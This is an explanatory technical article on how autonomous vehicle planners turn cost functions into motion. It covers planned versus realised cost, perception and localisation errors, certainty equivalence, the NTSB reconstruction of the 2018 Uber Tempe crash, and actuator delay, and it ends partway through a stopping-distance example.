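# The gap between planner objectives and realised outcomes in autonomous vehicle control

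## How a self-driving car turns an objective into motion

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Many times a second, the software scores possible motions for the next few seconds and starts on the one with the lowest score. The scoring rule is called the objective, or cost function, and it usually covers collision risk, progress, comfort and legality. Each score is based on a prediction, and the actual drive may turn out better or worse than predicted because sensors make errors, steering responds late and other people act unexpectedly.

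Each self-driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which its developers intend it to drive. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, below 70 km/h, without snow. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) explains that the most automated vehicles do all of the driving without human help. Nobody is therefore ready to correct a bad plan while such a vehicle drives inside its domain.

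### Once round the loop

The loop starts with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines their readings with a map to produce a state estimate, a best guess of the positions and motion of the car and the objects around it. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for testing driving software, describes a scheme in which this estimate includes a box around each detected vehicle or pedestrian. A prediction module then forecasts a series of future positions for each box. Some modules forecast several possible paths, with a probability for each. The planner relies solely on the resulting picture, which Berntorp (2017), in *Path Planning and Integrated Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes as incomplete and "occasionally even wrong".

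The planner picks a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple planner, PDM-Closed, that runs in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. PDM-Closed forecasts that every other road user will keep its current velocity. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lateral positions, the lane centre and one metre to either side. It then simulates four seconds of each candidate in steps of a tenth of a second, using a model of the controller and a simplified model of the car, and scores the simulated motion. It selects the highest-scoring candidate unless that candidate leads to a predicted collision within two seconds, in which case it applies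 an emergency brake instead.

A controller turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and actuators move the wheels and brakes. Berntorp describes the relation between planner and controller as an agreement in which the controller keeps the car within a specified distance of the trajectory, as long as the planner produces only trajectories that meet specified conditions, such as limited curvature.

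By this time the scene has changed, so the car takes new sensor readings and repeats the cycle, typically around ten times a second. It therefore carries out only the start of each plan. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes the same process in Aurora's driverless trucks, which propose behaviours, rank them, begin to follow the best and then repeat with fresh sensor data.

### The objective as a weighted sum

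In its simplest form the objective for a candidate trajectory is

J = w₁C + w₂P + w₃K + w₄L

where C rises with collision risk, P with lost progress, K with harsh or jerky motion, and L with breaches of traffic rules. The weights w₁ to w₄ set the exchange rate between these things. Recent planners keep close to this form. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) minimises a weighted sum of safety, comfort and travel efficiency. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts passenger preferences on one side and collision risk on the other, and holds the collision weight fixed, so that learning a passenger's tastes cannot lower it.

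In a plain sum, enough progress can outweigh a collision. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Mosaic*, a planner that chooses between the proposals of PDM-Closed and a learned planner. Their performance score starts as a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). They multiply this average by separate factors for collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction, so a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. The cost function is the score with its sign reversed.

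Invented sub-scores show how a small change in one estimate can change such a rule's choice. Suppose two candidates get full marks on every safety factor. One stays behind a cyclist and scores 1.0 for time to collision, 0.6 for progress and 1.0 for comfort, which gives (7 + 3 + 2)/14 = 0.857. The other overtakes and scores 0.70, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives 0.850, so the car stays behind. Time to collision is scored on a three-second scale, so 0.70 means 2.10 seconds. If the estimate had been 2.16 seconds, overtaking would have scored 0.860 and the car would have overtaken.

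### Planned cost, realised cost and the gap

Le Large and colleagues point out that their planner has to compute its scores while driving, from past observations and predictions, whereas the benchmark's metrics can use what really happened. The planned cost is the objective's value computed from the planner's estimates and predictions, and the realised cost is its value computed from what actually happens over the same period. The gap is the realised cost minus the planned cost. It is positive when things go worse than planned and negative when they go better, for instance when another driver unexpectedly gives way.

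A single positive gap does not prove that the planner made an error. Suppose the planner correctly puts the chance of a collision at 1% and assigns a collision a cost of 1,000, so the planned cost is 10. In 99 cases out of 100, the realised cost is 0 and the gap is −10. In the remaining case, the realised cost is 1,000 and the gap is +990, so the average gap is zero. To tell bad luck from bad estimates, an investigator needs to examine either many drives or the assumptions behind the planned cost.

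Those assumptions fall into four groups: the state estimate (s), the model of the vehicle's response (v), the prediction of other road users (r), and the assumption that nothing outside the planner's models will occur (u). Let capital letters stand for the truth. With the chosen trajectory held fixed, the gap splits as follows:

- state: J(S, v, r, u) − J(s, v, r, u)
- vehicle response: J(S, V, r, u) − J(S, v, r, u)
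- other road users: J(S, V, R, u) − J(S, V, r, u)
- unmodelled events: J(S, V, R, U) − J(S, V, R, u)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the four shares always add up to the whole gap. But the size of each share depends on the order of replacement, and four groups allow 24 orders. Banks face the same problem when they explain errors in loan-loss forecasts. Mei and Lin (2026) illustrate it in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* with a forecast of 16 sales at $2, against actual sales of 10 at $1. The forecast is $22 too high. Price accounts for $16 of the error if the analyst corrects it first, but only $10 if the analyst corrects volume first. This is because the two errors multiply, and their joint effect is assigned to whichever is corrected first. Mei and Lin recommend averaging over all orders, which gives the Shapley value, here $13 for price and $9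 for volume. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) also recommends this, because every order gives an exact split and the choice among them is arbitrary.

The nuPlan simulator gives planners the true positions of everything, so errors in the state estimate cannot cause any gap between a planner's objective and the outcome there. *Mosaic* still had 16 at-fault collisions in its nuPlan tests, compared with 25 for each of its two component planners alone.

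### A parked van

In a hypothetical case, a car is to pass a parked van with 0.60 m of clearance. The tracking software places the van 0.15 m farther from the car's path than it is, and steering lag brings the car another 0.10 m closer, which leaves 0.35 m. When the car is alongside and it is too late to respond, the van's door opens by 0.40 m, enough to hit the car. The planner treats parked vans as solid boxes and does not model their doors.

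In this example, the objective adds a penalty of 100 × (0.60 − d)² when the clearance d is below 0.60 m, and 1,000 for contact. All other terms are unchanged. The planned penalty is 0. The two errors raise it to 6.25 before the door opens. The open door then leaves the car 0.05 m too little room, so they make contact and the realised penalty is 1,000. The rest of the traffic moved as predicted, so other road users' share of the increase is zero and the table omits it.

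| Order of replacement | Van position | Steering lag | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van, lag, door | 2.25 | 4.00 | 993.75 |
| Door, van, lag | 14.25 | 969.75 | 16.00 |
| Door, lag, van | 975.00 | 9.00 | 16.00 |
| Average of all six orders | 329.00 | 325.75 | 345.25 |

Whichever cause comes last is assigned nearly all the blame. With the full 0.60 m, the car would have cleared the door by 0.20 m, and with only one of the two smaller errors it would still have got past. The contact required all three causes, so each gets about a third of the blame on average.

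Simulated crashes often have no single cause. Wang and colleagues ran two existing crash-finding programs against Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules. They could not trace 47 of the 98 collisions found by one program, or 190 of the 265 found by the other, to a single faulty module. Typically, several modules had erred before the impact.

Most errors, however, do no visible harm. The same researchers took 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven normally and added noise to the output of one module at a time. Noise of up to 0.1 m in the predicted positions of other road users caused failures in about 1% of runs, noise of up to 0.5 m in 17%, and noise of up to 1 m in 45%. One can infer little about the gap from the size of an error without knowing the scene, since misplacing the van on an empty road, for example, would have done no harm.

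### When the objective itself is wrong

In the van example, the objective was sensible but the car failed to achieve it. A car can also achieve exactly what its designers specified and still drive badly. Suppose an objective awards 10 points for a completed trip and 5 for half a trip, and deducts 4 for a crash. Driving halfway and crashing would score 1 point, while staying parked would score 0. A planner with perfect foresight would therefore set off and crash, with no gap between the score it computed and the score it received.

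*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found this fault to be common in published reward functions, which are objectives with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Of the nine functions for which the comparison could be calculated, seven gave a crash halfway to the destination a higher score than staying parked. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each function rated driving no better than not driving. Even for the strictest function, that rate was about 2,000 times the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The functions come from research papers, one of them about a racing game, so these results are weak evidence about the cars now on public roads.

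The two faults need different repairs, since a better sensor will not fix a bad objective and rewriting the objective will not correct the van's position.

Passing a van at 0.35 m hurts nobody, but designers penalise closeness because it tends to come before harm. Knox and colleagues class rewards for keeping a distance from other vehicles as reward shaping, which guides the car towards good driving rather than measuring the result, and they warn that optimising for it can lower overall performance. A clearance penalty is in effect the designers' allowance for a gap they expect between the planner's objective and the outcome. The penalty of 6.25 that built up before the door opened therefore measures lost margin, not damage.

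*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) notes that these rules are hard to write by hand and presents a method for learning them from data. Aurora also learns most of its costs, using examples of expert human driving. According to Bagnell, it adds fixed rules for rare situations such as wrong-way traffic on a motorway.

### Why feedback helps, and where it stops

Planning again from fresh measurements is a form of feedback that control engineers call model predictive control. As Findeisen, Allgöwer and colleagues explain in *Efficient Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, the controller optimises its inputs over a whole horizon but applies them only until the next measurement, then repeats the calculation. If steering lag has put the car 0.10 m off its trajectory while the van is still 20 m ahead, the next state estimate shows the deviation and the next plan can correct most of it in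 time.

This works only for errors that show up in the measurements. If the software's estimate of the van's position is off by the same 0.15 m in every cycle, every new plan contains that error, and the car can pass too close even when the controller follows the trajectory perfectly.

Delay sets a further limit, which a small model in *WheelCon* (2018), a platform for experiments on human steering, makes exact. At each time step the position error x changes by a disturbance r and a correction u:

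x(t+1) = x(t) + r(t) + u(t)

If a disturbance can push a car off course by up to one unit per step and a correction takes T steps to act, even the best possible controller, with a complete record of past errors and disturbances, has a worst-case error of T units, because the pushes from T steps add up before the first correction arrives. For example, if wind can push a car 2 cm sideways in each tenth of a second and corrections take 0.3 seconds, no controller can guarantee an error below 6 cm. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) adds a second term to this bound, for the limited rate at which information passes through sensing, communication and actuation.

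Even with flawless models, the car's actual path would differ somewhat from its planned path. Findeisen and colleagues observe that, with a finite planning horizon, repeated planning produces a path that differs from the path predicted in any one plan. The paths differ because each new plan includes a stretch of road beyond the end of the previous one. The change may well be an improvement, but a later plan cannot undo a collision.

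### Systems trained end to end

End-to-end driving systems such as Openpilot have no separate modules. A single neural network turns sensor data into control commands, and it does not have to compute a planned cost. The objective can instead be applied earlier, during training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes training the company's driving model in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions. For a network trained only in this way, the closest equivalent to a planned cost is the average cost of its behaviour in training, and the gap is the difference between that average and the cost of its behaviour on the road.

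Several companies combine joint training with explicit stages. Waymo's model predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. Motional describes a learned planner with a generator and a ranker. GM's *Compound AI* adds constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road to end-to-end learning. Aurora expects that any system claimed to be end-to-end "isn't, or won't be, in practice". These are the companies' own accounts, which are better evidence of how the systems are built than of how safe they are.

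The fourfold split also applies to a single network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned predictive models, that unsafe behaviour can still begin in the inferred state, the predicted dynamics, the objective, the planning or the conversion into action, and that diagnosis has to distinguish these sources. Distinguishing them is harder when the network outputs only steering and braking commands, because an investigator has no state estimate or forecast to replace with correct values.

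## Errors in what the sensors and the tracking software report

In the parked-van example, the state estimate given to the planner overstated the clearance by 15 cm. Such errors can enter at several stages between the sensor and the planner, and only some shrink as more data arrives.

### From a measurement to the state estimate

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. Detection software finds the groups of points that look like objects, draws a box around each and attaches a confidence score. Classification gives each box a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The prediction module uses the label to estimate what the object will do next. For instance, it usually predicts that a bicycle in a traffic lane will continue along that lane.

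Tracking software links the detections of one object over time. A single scan typically shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving, so the tracker works out velocity from a series of positions. A common method is the Kalman filter, which forecasts the next position and then corrects the forecast with the new measurement:

new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast), with K = P/(P + R)

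P is the variance of the forecast's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. Suppose the filter forecasts that a cyclist is 20.0 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the lidar measures 20.6 m, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Then K is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36 and the new estimate is 20.22 m. Its standard deviation is 0.24 m, lower than that of either input. The forecast depends on the object's history, so a tracker that discards the history also loses its estimate of the object's velocity.

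The car finds its own position (localisation) in much the same way. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Bot Auto's driverless trucks. Motion sensors update the truck's position 100 times a second. Ten times a second, the software also compares the lidar scan with two stored maps, one of three-dimensional shapes and one of the brightness of the road surface. It tries 8,000 positions and headings near the forecast, calculates how well the scan fits the maps at each, and passes the weighted average to a Kalman filter.

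A heading error causes a position error that grows with distance. If the truck's estimated heading is wrong by 0.3°, an object 100 m ahead appears about 0.5 m to one side of its true position on the map. Cheng and colleagues set 0.3° as their limit because a larger error can put another vehicle in the wrong lane.

### Noise, bias, and missing or invented objects

Random noise varies from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. Sixteen readings of a stationary van, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, give an average with a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

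Averaging more readings lowers the reported uncertainty but does not remove a constant bias. If all 16 readings are also 0.15 m too long, the average is still 0.15 m too long, but a filter that assumes pure noise reports an uncertainty of 0.05 m.

Biases have ordinary causes, both in the sensors and in their surroundings. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a dataset of 643 km of driving with several sensors, leaves out the data from one beam of an ageing lidar because that beam always measured distances too short. The radar used for the dataset has a known range offset of 0.31 m, which users have to correct for. When a road crew repainted lane markings in a new place, the part of Bot Auto's system that matches road brightness gave a biased position, while the part that matches shapes stayed accurate. A second source of information with different weaknesses can therefore expose a bias that more data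 from the first would not reveal.

Other errors concern whether an object exists or what it is. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner assigns no collision penalty to driving through the place where the pedestrian stands. If the detector reports an object that is not there, the car may swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. If it assigns an object the wrong class, the forecast of the object's movement may be wrong even when the bounding box is in exactly the right place.

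Missed objects seem to account for a minority of planning failures. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined collisions between the trajectories of several end-to-end planners and vehicles in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions involved a vehicle that the planner's own perception had missed, and 71% to 85% involved one it had detected. But the test counted a vehicle as detected if its reported centre was within 2 m of the true one, so the detected group can include serious position errors as well as failures of prediction and planning.

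### How accurately a car must know its own position

Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived limits on position error for a car that must always be able to confirm that it is within its lane. Working at Ford, they started from a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, which is roughly 100 times safer than American roads and about as safe as commercial aviation. They assumed that one failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, and split this allowance equally between the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle.

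Lane widths, road curvature and vehicle dimensions determine the alert limit, the largest position error the car can tolerate. For passenger cars, the sideways alert limit came to 0.57 m on freeways and 0.29 m on local streets. While driving, the system calculates a protection level, its current estimate of the largest position error it could be making. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system can no longer guarantee that the car is in its lane.

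Errors beyond the alert limit must be extremely rare, so everyday errors must be much smaller than the limit. Reid and colleagues require an accuracy of 0.20 m on freeways and 0.10 m on local streets, 95% of the time. The ratio of the alert limits to these figures matches a normal distribution, in which 95% of errors fall within about two standard deviations and only one in 100 million falls outside about 5.7. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, a system can meet the everyday figure and still exceed the limit too often. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) therefore stresses the detection of rare errors. It notes that aviation has monitored for them for decades, while research on more general sensors has intensified only in recent years.

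Recent systems meet the everyday limits on ordinary roads. Cheng and colleagues allow a sideways error of at most 20 cm, because a truck fills more of its lane than a car does. On urban roads, their root-mean-square error was 1.9 cm and their largest error was 7.1 cm. On typical highways, these rose to 2.2 cm, about a ninth of the limit, and 17.9 cm, which is close to it.

The researchers also selected 23 difficult highway recordings, with repaved roads, large trucks blocking the lidar's view, or mown verges, where mowing can lower the apparent terrain by a metre. Bot Auto's system passed all 23. Autoware failed 4 and Apollo failed 11, although both open-source systems had passed the urban test. The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers chose the recordings and built the winning system, but the failures show that a system with a good urban average can still fail on highways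 like these.

In *Boreas Road Trip*, a lidar-based method had a typical sideways error of about 2 cm on suburban and industrial routes, but it failed (an error of 3 m or more) on all eight tunnel runs and all four runs over an elevated highway. The researchers had deliberately kept the settings developed for suburban and industrial roads. Long stretches of similar wall give a lidar scan few features for locating the car along the road. A radar-based method completed six of the eight tunnel runs, although its typical error along the road was 0.89 m.

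With a map made on a clear day, roadside snowbanks raised the typical vertical error from 3.0 cm to 18.9 cm but the sideways error only from 1.4 cm to 2.5 cm. Most of the added error is vertical, so it is harmless for a planner choosing a position within its lane.

### Planning as if the best estimate were true

Many planners receive a single position for each object, without its uncertainty, and treat it as exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines it in two steps. The first step finds the best action for every possible state, assuming the controller can see the state perfectly. In the second, the controller takes the action found for the estimated state at each moment.

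In some problems this loses nothing. Suppose a car's true distance from the lane centre is x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the estimate and e is an error with mean zero and variance σ². The controller chooses a correction u, and the cost is (x + u)² + ru², where r sets the price of steering. The expected cost is

(x̂ + u)² + ru² + σ²

Poor sensors raise the cost through σ², but by the same amount whatever the controller does, so the best correction is always u = −x̂/(1 + r), which does not depend on σ. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives a similar explanation for a series of decisions under random disturbances. Terms proportional to a zero-mean disturbance average to zero, and its squared term does not depend on the controller's choice. In the standard case, certainty equivalence is optimal when the system is linear, the cost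 is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), the estimate is the mean of the possible states given the measurements, and there are no hard constraints, such as a limit on steering.

Collision costs do not meet the quadratic condition because they jump at contact. Suppose a car is about to pass a van at an estimated clearance of 0.5 m, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The vehicles touch if the true clearance is zero or less, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the estimate and has a probability of 0.6%. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m, zero is 1.67 standard deviations below the estimate and the probability is about 4.8%. A planner that uses only the estimate scores both cases as safe because the estimated clearance is 0.5 m in each.

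Sensor accuracy can change which action is best. If contact has a cost of 1,000, the expected collision cost of passing the van is about 6 with the better sensor and 48 with the worse one. If waiting behind the van has a cost of 20, the car should pass in the first case and wait in the second, but the certainty-equivalent planner passes in both.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much such a planner can lose. For a single decision, the bound is twice the largest change in cost that a state error of the expected size can produce. If the cost changes by 10 per metre and the expected error is 0.16 m, the loss is at most 3.2. But near contact, even a tiny error can change the cost by 1,000, the cost of a collision. The bound is then 2,000, which is too high to guarantee anything. The theorem therefore supports certainty equivalence for tasks where the cost changes gradually,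 such as lane centring, but not for passing close to a van.

They also point out that a certainty-equivalent controller never takes an action solely to gather information, because it treats its estimate of the state as exact. In traffic, such a planner would not slow down just to get a better look at an unclear shape.

One remedy is to pass the uncertainty on to the planner. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a design that passes localisation error, the spread of forecasts and the probabilities of other drivers' intentions to the planner as separate quantities. According to the paper, existing designs lack a principled way to do this while guaranteeing safety and running in real time. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) studied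 uncertainty about an object's class, such as a 60% chance that it is a pedestrian and a 40% chance that it is a cyclist. They compared two pipelines in closed-loop tests in the nuPlan simulator, where the simulator carries out each plan and errors in the plan affect what the car meets next. The pipeline that passed on more of the uncertainty handled complex scenarios better.

The stated uncertainty must be accurate, a concern that Shah and colleagues also raise. If the tracker reports a standard deviation of 0.2 m when the true figure is 0.3 m, a planner that uses it correctly will still underestimate the chance of touching the van by a factor of almost eight. Safety margins sized to sensor error, covered in a later section, depend on the same figure.

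### Why equal errors have unequal effects

A planner that reacts cautiously to every uncertainty will slow down even for errors that could not change its decision. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes using simulation to test whether resolving a given uncertainty would lead to a better plan. Developers choosing a detector also need to know which errors affect the plan, but standard scores mostly measure how closely the detector's bounding boxes match the true ones.

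Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, measure a perception error by how much it changes the planner's preference between actions. In their example, a car 2 m wide drives along the middle of a road 6 m wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 m left of the centre line, outside the car's path, but the perception system places it between 0 and 1 m left, in the car's path. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 points to hitting the cone and 5 to braking hard. Driving on is therefore 5 points better than braking given the cone's true position but 5 points worse given the reported one, so the error shifts the preference by 10 points and the car brakes unnecessarily.

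If the system had instead placed the cone between 2 and 3 m to the right, the error would be 5 m rather than 2 m, but the cone would still be clear of the car and driving on would still score better by 5.

The mathematics treats the error as a function Δμ, the reported probability density of the cone's position minus the true one. Another function, ΔU, gives the difference in utility between the two actions for each possible position of the cone, where utility is cost with the sign reversed. The shift in preference is

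Δξ = ∫ Δμ(x) ΔU(x) dx

Li and Yang use this to split any error into two parts. The planning-critical part has the same shape as ΔU and causes the whole shift, while the planning-invariant part has no effect on the choice. In their cone example, a third of the error, measured by squared size, is planning-critical, but none is in the variant with the cone on the right. A scene's final score is the largest loss of preference for the correct action over any alternative.

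This method can score a missed obstacle as a worse error when the obstacle is farther away. Li and Yang simulated a car at 14 m/s that fails to detect a stationary obstacle. The car can brake only gently, so it needs about 30 m to stop. Two other measures gave worse scores the closer the obstacle was, but Li and Yang's score was worst at 30 m, where detection would only just have prevented the crash. At 20 or 25 m, the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. The result depends on the planner's utility function, because earlier braking at 20 m would still soften the impact, and giving more weight to this would make the score for that error worse.

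In their tests on real detectors, one detector's standard nuScenes score tended to keep rising over 15 rounds of training, but its planning score improved little after the seventh. In another test, a detector that used only one lidar scan beat an older model on a measure that emphasises nearby objects, but had a worse planning score (−11.7 against −10.5) because it estimated velocity poorly. A version that used five scans had the best planning score of the three, at −9.1.

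Li and Yang also asked ten human drivers to judge which error was worse in 258 pairs of scenes that their score and another measure ranked differently. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score in 82% of comparisons with the standard nuScenes score, 66% with the measure that emphasises nearby objects, and a modest 61% with a measure of how far the error changes the planned path. Li and Yang's argument against judging errors by the path alone rests partly on individual scenes. In one, a false object barely altered the path but caused braking with a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of −76.4 m/s³, compared with a typical limit of about −1 m/s³.

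*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) describes an earlier method that does not depend on any one planner. It learns a cost function from human driving and weights errors by sensitivity, which is how steeply the cost changes as each surrounding object moves. In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts of the other vehicle's path were equally far from the truth, but the one that veered into the car's path had a sensitivity of 0.90 and the one that veered away had 0.21. On nuScenes data, an established detector scored lower when the evaluation demanded greater accuracy for the objects to which the plan was most sensitive, so some of its errors involved objects that mattered to the plan.

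Li and Yang object that a slope describes only small changes, and missing a vehicle is a large one. But they acknowledge that their own scores apply only to the planner that produced them. A developer who replaces the planner therefore has to grade the detector again. If the cost function undervalues pedestrians, both methods will also undervalue errors about them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

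| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
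| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; suppression ends, alarm sounds and system plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman when the SUV was more than 100 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Without them it could not detect that she was moving sideways, so it usually treated her as stationary. When she stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle long enough for the software to use her track again, it predicted that she would follow the lane. Assuming she walked at 1.4 m/s, a stationary forecast made 5.2 seconds before impact would have misplaced her by about 7 m at the moment of the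 crash.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from their observed movement, and only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

Uber chose to have its software hold back the brakes in an emergency for one second, or until the operator took over. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. During the delay, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within the braking limits after the delay, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

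Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. Invented figures show why this is a serious concern. If one moment in 100,000 is a real emergency and the software wrongly flags one harmless moment in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real emergency. If a second check makes independent mistakes at the same rate, requiring both checks to agree cuts this to about one false alarm for every ten real emergencies. Unnecessary hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded before Tempe, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms.

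A second check delays braking. During the one second of suppression, the SUV covered about 19 of the 22 m that separated it from the woman. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that immediate braking within the system's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. By this estimate, both the one-second wait and the slow build-up of braking force made the impact faster.

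Slowing the SUV would also have given the woman more time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system active. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. The simulated SUV avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

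Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the suppressed braking. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

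After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and kept an object's past positions when its class changed. The company said that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at the 72 km/h allowed in Tempe.

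## Delay, actuator limits and errors in the vehicle model

Uber designed its software to wait a second before braking, but every automated vehicle also has unwanted delays because its sensors, computers, brakes and steering take time to act. When the car responds, it may slow less or turn less sharply than the planner's equations predict. A plan can therefore go wrong while the car carries it out, even if it starts from a perfect state estimate.

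### The parts of the delay

Delay is the time between an event and the car's physical response to it. It includes the time spent waiting for the next sensor reading, computing, sending data and commands, and waiting for the brakes, steering or engine to respond.

Published delay figures come from very different vehicles. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) times the sensors and software of a small indoor model car. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (Raji, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) gives planner and controller run times for a full-size race car. *Drifting in the Future* (Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues, 2026) measures mechanical delay by comparing commands with responses in a Mercedes-AMG sports car with production steering and a V8 engine.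 The brake figure is the weakest because *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits it to a simulated car.

| Part of the delay | Time | Vehicle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 50 ms between readings | Model car | Lambertenghi and colleagues |
| Computing, whole driving system | 15 to 20 ms | Model car | Lambertenghi and colleagues |
| Computing, planner and controller | 15 ms and 5 ms | Race car | Raji and colleagues |
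| Communication by Wi-Fi | Within 50 ms | Model car | Lambertenghi and colleagues |
| Steering response | 140 ms | Sports car | Werner and colleagues |
| Engine response | 280 ms | Sports car | Werner and colleagues |
| Brake lag | 50 ms (first estimate 150 ms) | Simulated car | Wang and colleagues |

These figures do not add up to the delay of any one car, but they suggest that the mechanical parts can take longer than the computing. A car drifting sideways at 0.7 m/s when it should straighten up moves another 0.10 m in 140 ms, as much as the steering lag accounts for in the parked-van example.

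An event that happens just after a sensor reading goes undetected for almost 50 ms, until the next reading, and the average wait is 25 ms. Brake lag differs from a pure delay because the braking force starts to rise at once but takes time to reach its full value. The table gives the time the force takes to reach 63% of that value. Over a complete stop, a 50 ms lag adds almost as much distance as a 50 ms pure delay.

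Computing commands more carefully can delay the car's response. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a full cycle from sensor data to command took 17 ms with a simple controller. A controller that simulated 1,024 possible command sequences before each decision took 45 ms on one processor and 81 ms on another, which exceeded the 50 ms allowed for each cycle.

### Stopping distance

A car with speed v, delay T and constant deceleration a stops within

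d = vT + v²/(2a)

The term vT is the distance that the car covers before it starts to brake, and v²/(2a) is the braking distance.

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 7.6 m/s (17 mph) and can brake at 7 m/s² when a person appears 6 m ahead. The braking distance is 4.13 m. With a delay of 0.2 s, the car covers 1.52 m before it brakes and stops after 5.65 m, about 0.35 m short of the person. With a delay of 0.5 s, it covers 3.80 m before it brakes, which leaves 2.20 m to brake, and it hits the person at √(7.6² − 2 × 7 × 2.20), or about 5.2 m/s.

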